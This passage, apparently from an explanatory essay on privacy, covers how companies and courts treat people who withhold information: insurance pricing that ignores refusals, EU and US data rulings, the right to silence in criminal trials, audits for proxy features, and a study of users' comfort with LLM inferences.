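f(x) ≥ f(x′)

so nobody can gain by leaving something out. One of their three methods adapts logistic regression, a standard way to turn a weighted sum of answers into a yes-or-no decision. It codes every answer as zero or more, allows no negative weights, and counts a missing answer as zero. Leaving out an answer can therefore lower a person's score but never raise it.

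The methods were tested on credit records from four countries. On the Polish data, an ordinary model that filled blanks with typical values was right 78% of the time when applicants reported everything. When applicants withheld whatever hurt their applications, its accuracy fell to 50%, no better than a coin toss. The adapted logistic regression was right 77% of the time in both cases.

An insurer that uses Protected User Consent can meet the same condition by discarding fitness data whenever it would raise a customer's quote. Nobody then loses by sharing, and customers who don't share still pay the ordinary price. Krishnaswamy and colleagues meet it by making withholding less attractive, which disadvantages people with missing data. They acknowledge this and compare these people to immigrants who can't get a credit card because they have no credit history. They consider the disadvantage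 partly unavoidable, since everyone would submit a blank form if a blank form could succeed.

Leemann and colleagues object to treating a blank answer as the worst possible one, because this forces people to disclose while claiming to give them a choice. They argue that a company that wants people to disclose should make the question mandatory.

### Who pays for ignoring silence?

Suppose an insurer has 100 customers with the same base features. The 50 who share their fitness data cost it $2,000 each per year, and the 50 who withhold it cost $4,000 each, so the insurer needs $300,000 a year to break even. Under Protected User Consent, the sharers pay $2,000 each and the non-sharers pay $3,000 each, the average cost for all 100 customers. That brings in $250,000, which is $50,000 too little.

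Someone has to cover this shortfall. If the non-sharers do, they pay $4,000 each and lose their protection. If the sharers do, they pay $3,000 each and save nothing by sharing. If all 100 customers do, everyone pays $500 more, so sharers pay $2,500 and non-sharers $3,500. The insurer could also accept lower profits, or the government could provide a subsidy.

A similar shortfall appears in the earlier example of five applicants with scores from 20 to 100. If the insurer always paid silent applicants $60, the average score of all five, the unraveling would stop after the two best applicants disclosed. But the insurer would pay out $360 in total instead of $300.

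Competition makes the shortfall harder to cover. If one insurer charges sharers $2,500, a rival that insures only sharers can offer them $2,100 and still make a profit. The first insurer is then left with customers who cost $4,000 each. A rule against penalizing people who don't share therefore has to apply to every insurer, and even then a company could advertise mainly to people who own fitness trackers. The US health insurance market partly addresses this with *risk adjustment*, which moves money from insurers with healthier customers to those with sicker ones.

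People who would lose a discount will probably also fight such rules. Peppet cites the economist George Stigler, who observed that money moves from better risks to worse ones when companies can't tell them apart. Privacy debates usually set companies against consumers, but Peppet expected this one to set consumers against each other, with the wealthy and well educated often favoring disclosure.

Protected User Consent also protects people less as the base features become more detailed. Suppose the insurer adds grocery purchases to the base features, and 40 of the 50 costly customers and 10 of the 50 others have a particular shopping pattern. People with the pattern cost $3,600 on average, so a non-sharer with the pattern now pays that amount. A non-sharer without it pays $2,400, and the shortfall drops to $32,000. If groceries revealed everyone's costs exactly, every non-sharer would pay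 $4,000. The insurer would then have no shortfall, and the rule would protect nobody even though the insurer was still following it.

The method therefore needs a separate limit on which base features a company may use, such as the US rule that allows only five factors to affect a health premium. Without one, better data about everyone would gradually weaken the protection for people who refuse.

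### Why banning the question isn't enough

Lawmakers can restrict what a company collects, what it infers, or what it does with the result. The most familiar rules restrict collection. For example, the Americans with Disabilities Act forbids employers to ask job applicants about disabilities. But applicants whose answers would help them can still volunteer the information, as they can under salary-history bans. One of Peppet's students was frustrated to learn that another woman was telling every interviewer she didn't plan to have children in the next five years. The student felt this pressured the other women to say the same.

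A stricter law could forbid people to volunteer the information. US law forbids banks to disclose their examination results, because if healthy banks could disclose theirs, customers might flee the others. Peppet doubts that such a rule could work for individuals, since the First Amendment protects their right to talk about themselves.

Even when neither side mentions a fact, a decision-maker can use something correlated with it. Some American colleges promise to ignore whether applicants need financial aid. Applicants who need it tend to avoid binding early admission because it would stop them from comparing aid offers. A college can therefore keep its promise and still admit fewer people who need aid by giving more places to early applicants. Peppet concludes that restricting how decision-makers use information offers the best chance of limiting the pressure to disclose.

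### When an inference counts as sensitive data

European law places some limits on inference. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), organizations need special grounds, such as explicit consent, to process data about health, sexual orientation and several other sensitive subjects. In 2022, in case C-184/20, the EU Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian law that required an ethics commission to publish officials' declarations of interests, including the names of their spouses and partners. The court ruled that this information was sensitive because a partner's name can reveal someone's sexual orientation. In 2024, it applied similar reasoning to orders from an online pharmacy, even though customers may be buying medicine for someone else.

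Under these rulings, an insurer that infers diabetes from grocery purchases is probably processing health data, even though the customer never mentioned the disease. Treating a blank answer as health data because it raises the probability of diabetes from 10% to 25% would go a step further.

The rulings also make it hard to say where sensitive data ends. In *Data Is What Data Does* (2024), Daniel Solove argues that almost any personal data can now support a sensitive inference, so the law should focus on harm and risk instead. As models improve, more data counts as sensitive even if the law stays the same. A leaked draft of the European Commission's 2025 reform would have limited the stricter rules to data that directly reveals a sensitive fact, which would have largely undone the 2022 ruling. The Commission dropped this limit before publishing the proposal.

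The published version, known as the Digital Omnibus, instead proposed changing the definition of *personal data*. The GDPR covers only information about people who can be identified. Under the proposal, information wouldn't count as personal for an organization that had no reasonable means of identifying the person, even if another organization could. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the same dataset could then be personal data for one company and not for another. A data broker might hold detailed profiles without names, free of the GDPR's rules, and sell them to an insurer that could work out whose they were. As AI makes identification easier, a dataset could also become personal data without any change to its contents.

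EU governments have resisted the new definition. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that a leaked compromise text from February 2026 had removed it. The Council of the EU announced the governments' agreed position on October 21 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the governments want to keep the existing definition and add standards for pseudonymized data, from which organizations have removed direct identifiers. They still have to negotiate the final text with the European Parliament. noyb's *Ranking* (2026) analyzed more than 1,000 amendments that members of the Parliament had proposed to the privacy provisions. On November 17, Turki's *Digitaler Omnibus* (2026) still described the changes to the GDPR as planned.

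### The right to see and challenge an inference

People can't challenge an inference they don't know about. In case C-203/22, a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The EU Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that people in this position have a right to a clear explanation of how the system used their data to reach the result. A complicated formula isn't enough. The court suggested that a company could explain how far different data would have changed the outcome. If the company claims that the details are a trade secret, it must give them to a regulator or court, which decides what to disclose.

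Someone who left a question blank could use this right to ask how the result would have changed if they had answered. If "yes" and "no" would both have led to a lower price, the company must have been penalizing the silence itself. But the ruling concerns fully automated decisions with serious effects, so it may not help with a small price difference or a decision that a human really makes.

California's privacy law explicitly counts inferences as personal information when a business uses them to build a profile of someone. In 2022, the state's attorney general concluded that people can ask to see such inferences even if the business drew them from public records. The business doesn't have to reveal how it made them. The general right to delete data is narrower, because it covers only what a business collected from the person.

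Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt proposed going further in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019). They were concerned with inferences that invade privacy or damage reputations, that people can't easily verify, and that organizations use for important decisions. Before making one, an organization would have to explain three things:

- why the data is an acceptable basis for the inference;
- why the inference is acceptable and relevant to the decision;
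- whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable.

People could then challenge inferences they considered unreasonable.

An insurer might easily show that an inference from a blank answer is reliable. In the earlier example, 25% of silent applicants really did have diabetes. Showing that a refusal is an acceptable basis for a price would be harder, and better statistics wouldn't help. The proposal's strength is that it treats acceptability as a separate question, but it leaves the answer to courts or regulators.

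### Rules on what companies may do

The US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 bars health insurers from using genetic information to set premiums or decide who gets coverage. People with good test results therefore gain nothing by revealing them, and those who say nothing don't look worse by comparison. The act also counts relatives' test results and illnesses as genetic information, so it covers some of what an insurer could learn about someone from other people.

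Congress considered the act for more than a decade. Peppet thinks it passed because many people already opposed discrimination based on traits a person can't change. He expected less sympathy for people who want to hide something about their behavior, such as a criminal record. He also considers rules that limit the use of information paternalistic, because they apply even when both sides want to use it.

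California forbids businesses to retaliate against people who use their privacy rights, for example by charging them more after they opt out of the sale of their data. But it allows a price difference that is reasonably related to the data's value to the business. A shop that earns $5 a month from selling a customer's data could charge a customer who opts out about $5 a month more.

The ban also may not protect people who say nothing. Opting out is a right under the law, so charging people who opt out a higher price could count as retaliation. It's less clear that someone who never answers an optional question has used any right under the law.

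### Silence in criminal trials

Criminal courts have dealt with this problem for much longer. In *Griffin v. California* (1965), the prosecutor told jurors that the murder victim couldn't give her side of the story and that the defendant wouldn't. The US Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors and judges may not suggest that a defendant's silence is evidence of guilt. It said such comments penalize the use of a constitutional right and weaken it "by making its assertion costly". An insurer that charges people more for declining to answer arguably penalizes refusal in the same way.

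In *Carter v. Kentucky* (1981), the US Supreme Court held that if a defendant asks, the judge must tell jurors not to infer guilt from the defendant's choice not to testify. The court accepted that jurors might still speculate, and they probably do, because people find it hard to ignore something they have noticed. In a 2006 review of 48 studies, Nancy Steblay and colleagues found that inadmissible evidence still influenced mock jurors after a judge had told them to disregard it.

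A pricing model can be better than a juror at disregarding refusals, because its designers can train it to give them almost no weight. A language model that is given a whole application and told to ignore the blanks may, like a juror, still be influenced by them. An employer could be surer that the blanks had no effect if it removed the question and any answers from the applications before giving them to the model.

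In England and Wales, the Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994 lets jurors draw conclusions from silence in certain circumstances, such as when a defendant relies in court on a fact they could reasonably have mentioned to the police. But silence alone can't justify a conviction. Judges tell jurors that the prosecution must first have a case that calls for an answer. If the defendant didn't testify, jurors may count this against the defendant only if the sole sensible explanation is that they had no good answer to give.

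In a Home Office study, Bucke, Street and Brown (2000) found that the share of suspects who refused to answer any police questions fell from 10% to 6% after the change, with no clear rise in confessions or convictions. Making silence riskier put pressure on suspects to talk, though most of those who would have stayed silent may still have done so. The earlier figures came from a separate study, so other changes could also have contributed to the fall.

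The economist Daniel Seidmann and the legal scholar Alex Stein argued in *The Right to Silence Helps the Innocent* (2000) that ignoring silence can make other people's statements more believable. If silence counts against suspects, guilty ones have more reason to lie, and jurors trust innocent suspects less. The same could apply to an insurer's health form if nobody checks the answers. If the insurer ignores blank answers to the diabetes question, fewer people with diabetes will falsely answer "no", and the insurer can trust the "no" answers more. The argument doesn't apply to fitness tracker data or signed medical records, which people can't easily fake.

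The English safeguards would be demanding if applied to companies. An insurer would need other evidence that an applicant had diabetes before it could consider the blank answer, and it would have to rule out innocent explanations, such as a dislike of forms. Most companies face no such test. Even in the US, the ban on inferences from silence applies mainly to criminal trials, and the Supreme Court allowed such inferences in civil proceedings in 1976.

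### How could anyone check?

To tell whether a company penalizes people for not sharing data, an outsider would have to compare the price non-sharers pay with the average cost of everyone who has the same base features, which only the company knows. Comparing the prices of sharers and non-sharers isn't enough, because a fit person who shares their data should pay less than a non-sharer even under Protected User Consent. Leemann and colleagues had to use artificial data to measure exactly how far a model was from the ideal, because they needed to know the true probabilities.

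An auditor with access to the company's records could get close:

1. Fit a model to all customers, using only the approved base features and ignoring who refused.
2. Use it to calculate what each non-sharer should pay.
3. Compare the average with what the company charges non-sharers.

The result depends heavily on which features the first step uses. Suppose the company has deleted every record of who refused, but uses a browser privacy setting in its pricing. In the group of 100 customers, 40 of the 50 non-sharers have the setting turned on, compared with 10 of the 50 sharers. The setting has nothing to do with health, but a model that uses it will quote $3,600 to non-sharers who have it on and $2,400 to the others, as the grocery pattern did. Their average quote is $3,360. An auditor who used only age and state would calculate $3,000 and find the $360 penalty, while one who also accepted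 the privacy setting as a base feature would find no penalty.

An auditor can look for such *proxies*, features that stand in for the refusal, by testing whether the other data can predict who refused. But this test alone can't show which features to remove, because a feature such as age may predict both who declines a fitness app and what their medical care costs.

Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor (2011) proposed a method that can separate the two effects, in an article about discrimination in statistical models. The company first includes the refusal when it fits the model:

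cost = 2,000 + 2,000 × refused + 0 × privacy setting

"Refused" is 1 for non-sharers and 0 for sharers. The privacy setting gets a weight of zero because it doesn't help predict costs once the model includes "refused". The company then sets "refused" to 0.5, the average, for everyone and quotes every non-sharer $3,000. Groceries would keep some weight if they helped distinguish costly customers from others who had made the same choice about the app.

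A company has to record who refused in order to ignore refusals properly, and an auditor needs the same record to check whether people were penalized for refusing. A rule that made companies delete the record would make a penalty harder to find, without preventing a model from reconstructing the refusal from other data.

Regulators could also require an experiment in which an insurer doesn't offer the app to a randomly chosen group of customers, who therefore can't refuse it. Customers who declined the app should pay the same as customers in that group with the same approved features. This would detect penalties that work through proxies, provided the company couldn't identify the test group when it set prices.

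Audits help only if companies carry them out and publish honest results. New York City requires employers to have certain hiring software audited for racial and gender bias every year. In 2024, Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audits for only 18. They couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers have considerable freedom to decide whether the law applies to their software. Auditing whether software penalizes people for withholding information would be harder, because someone would also have to decide which features a company may use.

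### Which inferences people accept

Rules on use seem to match what many people care about. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what a language model could infer from their past conversations. The participants rated 215 inferences. They chose half themselves, and the researchers' software selected others that it classified as especially sensitive. The participants were few, lived in the US and were unusually familiar with AI, so their ratings are only a rough guide to what the wider public thinks.

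Most participants were more curious than upset, and rated their comfort with the inferences at about 4 out of 5 on average. But 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one. Their comfort depended heavily on who would use an inference and for what.

| Who would use the inference | Purpose | Average comfort (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| The AI company | Improving conversations | 3.75 |
| Advertisers | Choosing ads | 2.58 |
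| Other companies' tools | Acting for the user | 2.34 |

Each type of recipient was paired with only one purpose, so the ratings can't show whether the recipient or the purpose mattered more. In interviews, participants said they had chosen to deal with the AI company but not with the other recipients. Some feared that advertisers would exploit their weaknesses, such as a health problem.

Accuracy wasn't enough to make an inference acceptable. Participants considered 166 inferences accurate but didn't think 23 of those were useful for the system to know. One participant felt violated by a correct inference that drew on legal records related to gender identity. Inferences that were both surprising and intrusive had an average comfort rating of 1.74, compared with 3.17 for those that were intrusive but expected. People seem not to expect their refusals to reveal anything, so inferences from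 silence may also make them uncomfortable.

Participants also objected when the model treated material they had pasted in for a task as fact about them. One pasted in a job description, and the model attributed a detail from it to the participant. A company makes a similar mistake when it reads meaning into a question someone skipped only because they were in a hurry.

The participants wanted to correct false inferences, limit who could use accurate ones, and have some expire when a task was over. Several wanted the AI company to ask before passing anything on. Monteiro and colleagues warn that people could soon face too many such requests to consider each one properly. An insurer could also offer a discount to customers who agree, and it would then have another refusal to interpret when a customer said no.
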